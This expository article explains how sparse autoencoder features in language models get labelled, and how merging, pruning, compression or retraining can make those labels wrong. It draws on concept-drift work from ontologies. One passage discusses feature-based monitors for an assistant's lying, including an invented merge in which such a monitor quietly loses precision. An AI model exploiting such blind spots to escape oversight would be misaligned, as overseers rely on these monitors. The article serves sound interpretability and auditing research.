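# How merging, pruning and compressing learned features changes what a model's explanations mean

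## Learned features and the explanations built on them

A neural network computes its output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers mean nothing to a person reading them. Interpretability research tries to describe those numbers in words. One common method splits the network's internal state into *features*, units that are each active on only some inputs, and gives each a label, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". An auditor may then search the labels for anything to do with deception, and a monitoring program may raise an alarm whenever the feature with a particular label becomes active.

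People merge near-duplicate features, delete those that seem useless, train larger or smaller sets, and compress the network the features came from. Each feature's label is a line of text in a file, and none of these edits changes it. Whether the label still fits depends on what a feature is and how it was labeled.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation*. An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers that the network can add to an activation in a larger or smaller amount. Much of the field assumes that networks represent each concept as one such direction.

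A single neuron often doesn't correspond to a single concept, because many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of the features whose directions overlap with it.

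The smallest example stores two features, each either 0 or 1, in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that the first feature is on, −1 means the second is on, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and h is again 0. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², and a suitable nonlinear readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. For p = 0.01, that is about 99%. A linear readout of the same number recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are. Features stored together in this way can therefore be recovered if few are on at once and the readout is nonlinear.

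Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of crowding than they seem. Shi and colleagues point out that two neurons both respond to two features, even without crowding, when the features' directions are perpendicular but rotated 45° from the neurons' axes.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train on the activations of another network. It rebuilds each activation from a few active features out of many, in two steps:

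z = σ(Ux + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is an activation from one layer, and z has one entry per feature. The first line is the encoder. Each feature has a row in U, which measures how well the activation matches the feature, and an entry in b, which adjusts the threshold for a match. The function σ then sets most entries of z to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has a column in D, called its *decoder direction*. The SAE multiplies each column by the feature's entry in z, then adds the results and a constant offset c to get the rebuilt activation x̂. The features together form the *dictionary*, whose size the researcher chooses. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

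In the original recipe for language models, σ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the entries of z multiplied by a constant λ that researchers have to tune. The penalty pushes the SAE towards few active features. It also biases their values downwards, since training can reduce the penalty by shrinking an entry as well as by setting it to zero.

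Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the sparsity penalty. Their TopK function keeps the k largest entries for each token and zeroes the rest, which sets the number of active features directly. Another variant, JumpReLU, gives each feature a learned threshold. Under ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature's own weights and threshold determine whether it is active on a given activation. Under TopK, this also depends on the values of the other features, so a feature can become inactive because another feature's value increased, even if its own weights haven't changed.

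Researchers report two scores for nearly every SAE. L0 is the average number of active features per token. Unexplained variance is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. For all three Claude dictionaries, L0 was below 300 and the features explained at least 65% of the variance, so they may leave up to 35% unexplained.

Neither score measures whether the features are the right ones. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct activations perfectly and have no structure worth interpreting. The problem also occurs with finite dictionaries. In a synthetic test that Shi and colleagues review, experimenters built activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries of the same size on them. Two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but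 learned features close to only 3 of the true directions.

A stricter test puts the rebuilt activation back into the model and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. With a dictionary of 16 million features, GPT-4's loss rose to what Gao and colleagues would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more lenient scale, where 0% is the loss with the activation erased and 100% is the model's original loss.

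### How a feature gets its label

This training does not attach words to features. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish a feature, which is a number that a network computes, from a concept, which is a quality that people can describe in language. They treat mapping one to the other as a separate task. The basic procedure is to run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common.

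*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early procedure for labelling features and scoring the labels. It takes a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, ranks the fragments by how strongly they activate a feature, and shows five of the top twenty to GPT-4, which writes a label. GPT-3.5 then uses only the label to predict how active the feature is on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The label scores higher when the predictions are closer to the actual activations.

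A label based on only ten strongly activating fragments can be too narrow. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found responds most strongly almost entirely to the bridge, but it also responds more weakly to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" scored well because the scoring method hardly penalised labels for covering too much.

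In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) directly studied the trade-off between specificity and coverage in feature labels. They had a language model label each feature from forty short excerpts, then tested whether a model given only the label could tell activating passages from non-activating ones, a test they call detection. Labels written from the most strongly activating examples were concise and specific but failed on weaker activations. Labels written from the whole range of activations covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Some features were hard to label either way. One made the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description. A label for such a feature has to describe its effect on the output.

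Labelling a million features would cost an estimated $200 or so, while checking the labels with detection scoring would cost an estimated $588 per 100,000 features. Checking a label therefore costs roughly thirty times as much as writing one, which makes it tempting not to recheck labels after something changes.

Labelling methods have since improved. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws examples from every quartile of a feature's activation and tests the label on harder negatives, which are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposes competing labels and writes prompts to test them. The resulting labels were better than labels written in a single pass. Free-text labels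 can also be vague, and similar features may get descriptions that don't match. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free text with a structured language that was about as accurate and more consistent.

A convincing label is only weak evidence for a feature. Shi and colleagues describe an older experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sentence sets for the model's own coordinates and in 82% of the sets for random directions.

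### What people build from labels

The simplest use is a monitor, which takes a feature's activation as a sign that the labelled concept is present. For concepts known in advance, SAEs have tended to perform worse than simpler detectors. Peng and colleagues argue that the strength of SAEs is in finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. If they are right, labels matter more, because the label is then the finding itself and there is no prior definition to check it against.

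In an intervention, researchers set a feature's activation and observe how the model's output changes. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When they set the "code error" feature to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output that a correct program would have given. Such results support a feature's label in a way that a list of passages activating it cannot, because they show how the feature affects the output.

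Circuit graphs link many labelled features together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate the computation inside a layer, and drew arrows between features to trace how a model reaches a given output. For example, the model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph runs from features for each word to features that promote its initial. A raw graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers kept only the influential part. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then drew similar features as one box with one name.

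Grouping features into a box leaves the dictionary intact, but a reader of the graph sees the box. Its name may rest on labels alone. The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* has a language model group features using their descriptions. On a two-step task about capitals, it recovered a box for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* objects that labels drawn from text are often not tested by intervention, and instead groups features by their responses to prompts written for that purpose. A wrong label does more damage in a graph than in a list, because readers interpret the downstream boxes partly through it.

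### Architectures with built-in concepts

Some networks have readable units by design. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a set of named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then computes its answer from those predictions. People choose the concepts before training, as Peng and colleagues stress, whereas an SAE's features are learned first and labelled later. The label of a bottleneck unit is a training target, so anyone with annotated examples can measure how far the unit's predictions differ from the annotations.

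A *prototype network* classifies an input by comparing it with stored representations of pieces of training examples, often image patches, and turning the similarities into a score for every class. The matching example serves as the explanation. For instance, the network might classify a bird as a cardinal because its crest resembles the crest in a certain photograph. The prototype is labeled with that photograph rather than with words, so the reader has to describe what it represents.

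### Four ways to change the units

*Merging features* replaces two or more features with one. People do this because some features are redundant and because going through many of them is tedious. In the Claude dictionaries, one "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary became two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-feature dictionary. Someone who only wants to know whether a text concerns San Francisco may well prefer the single feature.

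*Pruning features* deletes them from the dictionary. Dead features are the natural candidates, since they take up memory and never seem to activate. About 65% of the features in the largest Claude dictionary never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. But whether a feature counts as dead depends on the sample. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one dictionary for the model Gemma 2 9B never activated on 10 million tokens of web text cut into short passages. With longer passages the share fell to 5%, and on text closer to the SAE's training data it was 1%.

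*Pruning or quantizing the model's weights* compresses the underlying network instead of the dictionary. Weight pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Both reduce the memory or compute needed to run a model, and they are rarely done for interpretability. Every row of U and every column of D stays the same, but the activations that go into the encoder change.

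Retraining a dictionary at another size produces a new set of features from the same model. A larger dictionary covers rarer concepts, but even in one with 34 million features, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, all of which the model could list. A smaller dictionary takes less compute and gives people less to read. The new features have no labels, so someone must write them or match the new features to old ones and copy their labels.

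Deleting a truly dead feature should leave the other labels as good as they were. It is less clear which of the remaining operations leave a label true, because each keeps or copies the label while changing the feature, its input or its neighbours.

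## What the meaning of a feature consists of

To judge whether an edit changed a feature's meaning, we need to know what could have changed. People who maintain *ontologies* (formal vocabularies that state the logical relations between concepts) faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. For example, an archive may keep the heading "middle class" for a century while the properties of the middle class change, so a search for it returns documents about rather different people.

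### Label, intension and extension

Wang, Schlobach and Klein first attempted a general account in *What Is Concept Drift and How to Measure It?* (2010) and extended it in *Concept drift and how to identify it* (2011). They divide the meaning of a concept into three parts. The *label* is the words that name the concept, the *intension* is the set of properties that define it, and the *extension* is the set of things it applies to.

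Wang and colleagues use the European Union as their running example. Its extension grew from 25 countries in 2006 to 27 in 2007. Its label used to be "European Community". Its intension went from a union based on economic treaties to a political, military and social organisation. These changes came at different times, so asking only whether "the meaning" had changed would hide most of what happened. Wang and colleagues compare two versions of a concept part by part, scoring similarity from 0 to 1 and counting any score below 1 as drift in that part.

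By this standard a single new member country is already drift, so they add coarser notions for telling large changes from small ones. These notions depend on whether a concept can persist while its meaning changes, which requires something to stay fixed. They therefore separate the intension's rigid properties, which never change, from the rest, and treat two versions as the same concept only if their rigid properties are equivalent. One can then measure the concept's *stability*, which is how similar its versions are over time, and look for a *shift*, where part of the meaning moves to another concept. For example, the six founding members of the 1950s are now closer to the extension of "Central European states" than to that of "EU country".

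On the *morphing* view, each concept exists at only one moment and turns into the most similar concept at the next. These links form a morphing chain, whose *strength* is the similarity between linked concepts. A *split* occurs when a concept's label, intension and extension lead to different successors.

Both views are useful for learned features. When someone edits a dictionary in place, feature 412 keeps its number, so one can ask how much it has drifted. But the number is only a position in a file, and nobody has declared which of the feature's properties are rigid. When someone retrains the dictionary, the new feature 412 is unrelated to the old one, so only the morphing view applies, and the result depends on how one scores similarity between old and new features. This risks a split, in which the old label goes to one new feature while another is active on the old feature's inputs.

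The 2011 article covers splits but not merges. *Towards Formalizing Concept Drift and Its Variants* (Shi, Janowicz and colleagues, 2024) defines several concepts as merging into one if each is similar enough to the result, both overall and in wording. Shi and colleagues applied this definition to keywords from four years of a conference on spatial information and found that "spatial reasoning" had split in two by 2001 and merged into "qualitative spatial reasoning" by 2011. The definition fits archives, where researchers look for merges that have already happened. It doesn't fit feature dictionaries, because an engineer can merge two features that have almost nothing in common, and those merges damage a label most.

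### A case study, and an objection

Wang and colleagues tried their methods in four case studies, which covered a vocabulary for political analysis, the general-purpose DBpedia, a legal ontology and three biomedical ontologies. Experts found some of the results useful in three of the four cases, though the article doesn't present this as a formal evaluation. *Detecting and Reporting Extensional Concept Drift in Statistical Linked Data*, a later paper by Meroño-Peñuela, Guéret, Schlobach and colleagues, has clearer numbers. It compares occupations in the Dutch censuses of 1889 and 1899 for one province. Experts had already assigned each occupation to a code in a standard historical classification, and these codes determined which occupations counted as the same in both years. The census tables give only head counts, so the researchers used the number of people in an occupation as its extension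 and tested whether the counts in the two years could have come from the same distribution.

The test found drift in 42 of 217 occupations, including tailors, barbers and people who loaded ships, but not in contractors. It used a 5% significance level, so about 11 occupations would have seemed to drift by chance even if none had. A more basic weakness is that the test compared only the number of people in each occupation, not who they were. If all the tailors of 1889 had left the trade and equally many newcomers had replaced them, the test would have found no drift. A feature's activation rate has the same weakness, because a feature could be active on 200 tokens per million both before and after an edit without any of those tokens being the same.

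In *On the Semantics of Concept Drift*, Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues follow the philosopher Gottlob Frege in placing a concept's sense in its intension, and they reserve "concept drift" for changes in intension. They object to counting changes of extension as drift. The extension of "pig" changes whenever a pig is born or slaughtered, but the concept stays the same. Similarly, a country can get a new government without any change in what "government" means. For a change in intension to count as drift, the core of the intension has to survive. If a word ends up attached to a different concept, they call it *conceptual replacement*. "Cute" once meant "clever", then "cunning", and now means "attractive", although the concept of cleverness hasn't changed.

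Replacement is the closer parallel to what can happen to a feature's label. The objection about pigs also applies to features, because a feature's activations accumulate as the model reads more text, and this should not count as a change of meaning. Fixing a set of reference inputs and taking the feature's extension over those alone avoids the problem. Any difference between two measurements must then come from the feature, from other features that compete with it, or from the model that computes the activations.

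### The other sense of concept drift

In machine learning, "concept drift" has a statistical meaning. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define a concept as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y), where X describes the inputs and Y is the class that a classifier should assign to them. The concept drifts between times t and u if

Pₜ(X, Y) ≠ Pᵤ(X, Y)

An important special case is class drift, a change in P(Y | X), where the same input now has a different correct answer. A tax return that used to be compliant may no longer be after the law changes. The input distribution P(X) can also change on its own, for instance if more people become self-employed while the law stays the same.

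In these cases the world changes while the model stays the same. Merging features or compressing a network changes the feature but leaves the texts and the correct answers as they were. Both kinds of change may affect a monitor at once, and the alarms alone won't show which one caused the problem. If users start to phrase things differently, the monitor needs new examples. If a merge has broadened the feature, new examples won't help, but undoing the merge or rewriting the label will.

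Webb and colleagues also considered the classical definition of a concept as a set of instances, but rejected it for data streams. Many instances in a stream appear only once, so the sets from two periods don't overlap, leaving nothing to compare. This is a second reason to measure a feature's extension on fixed reference inputs rather than on whatever text a deployed model processes.

### Four parts of a feature's meaning

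A feature has a label, just as a concept in an ontology does, and its extension is the set of reference inputs on which it is active. In an ontology, the intension is a list of properties that people can read, such as "international organisation of European states". A feature's intension consists of the encoder weights, the threshold and the decoder direction, which together determine when the feature is active and what it then adds to the activation. People cannot read these numbers, so the label has to serve as both the feature's name and its definition, and a reader who has only an outdated label has no separate definition to check it against.

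Many researchers identify a feature with its decoder direction alone. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat it as a pair of encoder weights and decoder direction. The two can be informative at different depths of a network. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng counted the features whose weights link them to a coherent group of tokens. Features linked by their encoder weights were common in early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Features linked by their decoder direction were nearly absent in the earliest layers but made up over half of the features in the last layer.

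A direction can also be confused with what it represents, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) traces this confusion to the word "feature". Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal component that carries information, from its *content*, what that information is about. If a direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the direction is the vehicle and the bridge is the content. Changing one doesn't necessarily change the other.

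Unlike a concept in an ontology, which has no consequences until someone uses it, a feature is part of a running computation, so we add a fourth part to its meaning. This part is the *effect*, which is how the model's output changes when someone removes or strengthens the feature. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but makes the model write about war when amplified. Neither topic alone is a good label, but together they suggest a feature for war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

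In one study, labels written from activating text better predicted what would activate a feature, while labels written from the tokens a feature promotes better predicted its effect. The margins were up to 15–30%. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests.

The two kinds of evidence can diverge completely. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave features from two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens its direction promotes. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those promoted tokens. Few features scored high on both. One feature was clearly active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it slightly did nothing, and amplifying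 it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

There is some agreement that the definition of a feature's meaning should include the feature's effect on the model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt a two-part test from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. Under this test, part of a model represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise says that strengthening or suppressing a feature should influence behaviour related to its concept. Standard labels are based only on activations, so they have passed only the first part of this test.

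A feature's effect is harder to specify than its extension. When Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce well-known steering results on Llama 3.1, the outcome depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. A feature therefore has many effects, and comparing them before and after an edit requires using the same prompts and the same intervention both times. Setting the feature to zero avoids having to choose a strength. Liu and Deng did this for features whose decoder directions pointed to a particular token. That token's score changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, against 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features active at the same position.

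### Concepts as sets of inputs

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues work out how much of a feature's meaning its extension alone can explain. They reason that people label features from examples, so in practice a feature's interpretation depends on a set of examples and not on a vector.

Let X be the set of activations under study. A human concept C is a subset of X, for instance all activations at tokens that name a bridge. Feature i picks out a subset as well:

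Nᵢ = {x in X : zᵢ(x) > 0}

Features can also work together. For a group of features M, let θ be the set of inputs that activate every feature in M. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three degrees of match between θ and C.

*Detection* requires only that θ cover C. This is a weak condition, since a feature that is active on everything detects every concept. *Separation* requires that θ also exclude everything in X that isn't in C. Its error is the probability of the symmetric difference,

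C Δ θ = (C \ θ) ∪ (θ \ C)

which contains the inputs that the features miss and those that they wrongly include. *Approximation* makes the same comparison over the whole space of possible activations, including regions where the data has no points, and allows a small error. It matters when a model meets text unlike anything in the sample.

Under ReLU, the inputs that activate a feature lie on one side of a flat boundary, so a single feature can separate a concept from others only if a flat boundary can. A concept surrounded by other concepts needs several features. In a two-dimensional test, the best single ReLU feature for such a concept had an F1 score of 0.405, and seven features together reached 0.887. F1 is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of activating inputs that belong to the concept, and *recall*, the share of the concept's inputs that activate the feature. A feature that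 looks far too broad by itself may therefore supply a boundary that a useful combination needs.

### An invented merge

In this invented example, an auditor has a reference text of one million tokens and a dictionary of features. Feature 412, labeled "the assistant says what it represents as false", is active on 200 tokens, and the label is right for 180 of them. Another 60 tokens fit the label but don't activate the feature. Feature 977, labeled "a story character lies", is active on 1,800 other tokens, none of which fits the label of 412. An engineer merges the two features because both concern lying. The merged feature is active wherever either was and keeps the label of 412.

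| Measured against the label of 412 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which the feature is active | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correct activations | 180 | 180 |
| Precision | 90% | 9% |
| Recall | 75% | 75% |
| Tokens in the symmetric difference | 80 | 1,880 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.16 |

The Jaccard overlap between the old and new extensions (the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union) is 200/2,000, or 0.1. Nine in ten of the tokens that now activate the feature did not activate it before.

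Recall hasn't changed, and it can't fall in a merge of this kind, because the merged feature is active on everything that activated feature 412. An auditor who tests the merged feature only on known cases of the assistant lying will get the same result as before. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.992% to 99.812%, because almost all tokens have nothing to do with lying. The auditor can find the damage only by checking what else activates the merged feature.

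A new label could restore the precision. If 977 was right every time, the label "someone says something false" would be correct for at least 1,980 of the 2,000 tokens, or 99%. But an auditor could no longer use this feature to tell when the assistant itself was lying.

A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If two features' boundaries aren't parallel, no single ReLU feature can match the union of their active regions over the whole space. A merged feature with one row of encoder weights might match that union on the reference text but differ from it elsewhere.

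### Extent, intent and closure

Whether the distinction between the two kinds of lie is lost altogether depends on the rest of the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues describe this with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that organises objects by the attributes they share. Here the objects are inputs and the attributes are features. Two maps connect them:

f(A) = the features that are active on every input in A

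g(M) = the inputs on which every feature in M is active

Enlarging A never adds features to f(A), and enlarging M never adds inputs to g(M). Applying f and then g to A gives g(f(A)), the *closure* of A, which is the smallest set containing A that the dictionary can pick out by requiring features to be active together. If f(E) = M and g(M) = E, the set of inputs E and the set of features M form a formal concept with *extent* E and *intent* M. An extent is an extension in the sense used above. An intent differs from an intension, because an intent is a list of features and the intension of a feature is its own weights and threshold.

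In the invented example, let A be the 180 tokens on which feature 412 was correct. Before the merge, the closure of A lay within the 200 tokens that activated 412. After the merge, it may include story characters' lies, unless another feature is active on all of A and inactive on the stories. A feature for "text written by the assistant" would exclude the stories if users wrote them, but not if the assistant did. The merged feature's label is wrong in either case, but if users wrote the stories, the dictionary's features can still distinguish the two kinds of lie.

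### Whose concepts?

The merged feature responds to lies by assistants and to lies by fictional characters. One could call it polysemantic, or equally say that it responds to a single concept, falsehood in text. Zhang and colleagues argue that polysemanticity is always relative to a vocabulary. They cite a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars, and that the researcher Nick Cammarata interprets as a detector for a shape they share. On their account these readings are compatible, because the neuron responds to one set of inputs, and people happen to have words for two parts of that set but not for the whole.

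Some sets of inputs have no name but are easy to recognise once found. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the inputs that activated both a feature for forms of "add" and a feature for verbs related to sorting were the words "add", "insert" and "delete". Other combinations of features were active together far more often than chance would predict, but the researchers could not identify a meaning for them. So not every feature is meaningful just because meaning is relative to a vocabulary. But because it is relative, a claim to have merged two features "without creating polysemanticity" is incomplete until someone specifies which concepts have to stay distinct.

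A more serious objection to defining concepts by examples is that many concepts fit the same examples. Zhang and colleagues' own results show that this can be badly misleading. They looked for features that stood for the first letter of a token, a concept with an exact definition. A rule for the feature that best matched "b" had an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the full vocabulary. The feature was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to respond to something like a "b" near the start. Across 36 dictionaries, only 5% of the features chosen for a letter had an extension that roughly matched the letter.

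A larger and more varied set of reference inputs reduces this problem but does not remove it, because any finite sample leaves some rules indistinguishable. Treating a feature as the set of inputs that activate it also discards how strongly each input does so. If an edit halved a feature's value on every input, its extension would stay the same, but the feature would add only half as much to the activation. The extension is the easiest part of a feature's meaning to compare, but a comparison should also cover the intension and the effect.

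### Hard cases

Suppose an engineer keeps the encoder weights and threshold of feature 412 but replaces its decoder direction with the average of its own and that of feature 977. The feature is still active on the same tokens with the same values, so a monitor that reads those values will work as well as before. But amplifying the feature may now push the model towards fiction about liars. The label still fits the tokens that activate the feature, but it no longer describes the effect of amplifying it.

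A feature's direction can change without its meaning changing. If someone rotated the whole activation space and adjusted every weight that reads from it or writes to it, each feature's direction would be a different list of numbers, but the model would compute exactly the same outputs. In the philosophers' terms, the vehicles would have changed while the contents stayed the same. Directions are therefore comparable only relative to the network that uses them, and a change of direction matters because of how it changes the feature's extension or effect. The four-part definition counts the rotation as a change of intension, which is strictly correct, but the features' labels would not need rewriting.

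Thresholds cause the opposite error. Zhang and colleagues note that a direction determines a set of activating inputs only together with its bias and activation function. If someone lowers the threshold of feature 412 so that it activates on 1,000 tokens, including the original 200, the old and new directions match perfectly, but the Jaccard overlap of the extensions is only 0.2. If the direction is fixed and the threshold is absolute, lowering the threshold can only add inputs and raising it can only remove them. Raising the threshold of the Golden Gate Bridge feature would first remove the other bridges and the San Francisco landmarks that activate it weakly, which would make its label more accurate. Under TopK, competing features can also change which inputs activate a feature.

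A feature can also lose its effect while its other properties stay the same. Suppose someone prunes weights in the layers after the one that the dictionary describes. On a given text, every activation up to that layer is the same as before, so feature 412 keeps its weights, values and extension. But if the pruned weights were the ones that used its direction, setting the feature to zero no longer changes what the model writes. By the test that Ronge and colleagues adopt, the feature has stopped representing its concept, even though its activations have not changed.

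Whether a feature influences the model's output matters more for some labels than for others. The label "a story character lies" describes the text, and a feature can remain a reliable sign of such lies without influencing anything. The label "the assistant says what it represents as false" describes what the model itself is doing. If the feature no longer affects what the assistant says, it may still coincide with the assistant's lies, but an auditor can't suppress it to prevent them or cite it as their cause.

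## When two features count as the same

Anyone who merges two features, or copies a label from a feature in an old dictionary to one in a new dictionary, treats the two features as the same and must first decide which features correspond. People who join ontologies call this task *matching*. They usually specify how two concepts are related, which is more informative than only saying whether they are the same.

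### Relations between concepts

Two concepts are *equivalent* if they apply to the same things, as "car" and "automobile" do. "Bridge" is *broader* than "suspension bridge", which is the *narrower* concept. "Bridge" and "San Francisco landmark" *overlap*, because the Golden Gate Bridge is both but each concept also covers things the other doesn't. "Bridge" and "tunnel" are *disjoint*, since nothing is both.

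The extensions of two features can be related in the same ways. Each invented pair below compares a feature A with a feature B on a fixed set of reference inputs.

| Relation of A to B | Inputs activating A | Inputs activating B | Inputs activating both | Jaccard overlap | Share of A's inputs that activate B | Share of B's inputs that activate A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
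| Narrower | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Broader | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Overlapping | 150 | 150 | 100 | 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| Disjoint | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A Jaccard overlap of 0.5 can mean that feature A fires only where B does, that B fires only where A does, or that the two partly overlap. Distinguishing these cases requires both the share of A's activations where B also fires and the share of B's activations where A also fires. No score that stays the same when A and B are swapped can show which feature is broader.

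The relation between features A and B determines which label a merged feature can keep. Suppose the merged feature is active wherever A or B was. If A and B were equivalent, both labels still fit. If A was narrower, B's label still fits because the merged feature is active on the same inputs as B, but A's label is wrong for the inputs where only B was active. If the two overlapped or were disjoint, both labels are too narrow. So an engineer can keep either label without checking only if A and B were equivalent. Even when the broader label fits, nobody can use the merged feature to find the narrower concept. In an ontology, a wrong match may even imply new relations between other concepts.

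Being active on the same inputs is not quite enough to make two features the same, because they can still have different effects on the output.

### Scores and matching rules

Comparing extensions requires running the model on a lot of text. Most matching methods avoid this by comparing decoder directions. The *decoder cosine* of two directions d and e is

cos(d, e) = (d · e) / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

The decoder cosine of two features is 1 if their decoder directions point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It doesn't depend on thresholds, so a feature with only its threshold changed still has a cosine of 1 with its old version.

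When two features have fairly close directions, the cosine between them is a good guide to how similarly they activate. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for the small language model GPT-2. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the features activated.

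A rule is still needed to turn scores into matches, and different rules can give different matches. Suppose dictionary P has two features whose directions lie in a plane at 0° and 55°, and dictionary Q has two in the same plane at 30° and 90°.

- A *one-way match* pairs each feature in P with the most similar feature in Q. Both features in P get the one at 30°.
- *Mutual nearest neighbours* are pairs in which each feature is the other's best match. Only 55° and 30° qualify, and the other two features stay unmatched.
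- A *one-to-one assignment* gives every feature a different partner and maximises the total cosine. It pairs 0° with 30° and 55° with 90°, for a total of 1.69. The alternative has a total of only 0.91. The feature at 55° loses its nearest neighbour so that the feature at 0° can have a partner.

One-way matching always finds a partner for each feature, even if nothing similar exists, and so does one-to-one assignment between dictionaries of equal size. Researchers therefore usually require a minimum cosine similarity, often 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46°.

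One-way matching and one-to-one assignment mostly agree on real dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports essentially the same share of common features with both. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of features that the two rules matched. In Paulo and Belrose's test, one-to-one assignment gave some features a worse partner because another feature had already taken their nearest neighbour. In those cases, two features in one dictionary were closest to the same feature in the other, which may mean that one SAE had split a concept that the other kept whole.

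### SAE Match

Researchers also match features between layers of a model, to follow a concept as the model processes it. SAE Match (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2025) does this by comparing decoder directions. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026), which uses SAE Match as a baseline, describes its steps. The method multiplies each feature's decoder direction by the feature's smallest positive activation in a large text, which stands in for the feature's threshold. It then chooses the one-to-one assignment between the two layers' features that gives the smallest total squared distance between scaled directions. For layers that are far apart, one can match each layer with the next and chain the results.

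Cosine similarity doesn't account for thresholds, and the scaling partly corrects for this. Two features with the same direction and minimum activations of 1 and 3 have a cosine of 1, but their scaled directions are 2 apart. However, the distance now depends on the minimum activations as well as the directions, so two perpendicular features with minimum activations of 0.1 are only 0.14 apart, even though their cosine is 0.

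The method's good results also may not generalise well. Balagansky and colleagues tested it on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed, and they think the results probably depend on this.

### Comparing features by their contexts

Cao and colleagues compare features across layers using records of the contexts in which each feature is active. They argue against comparing decoder directions because each SAE learns to reconstruct the activations of its own layer, and the same vector may represent different things in different layers.

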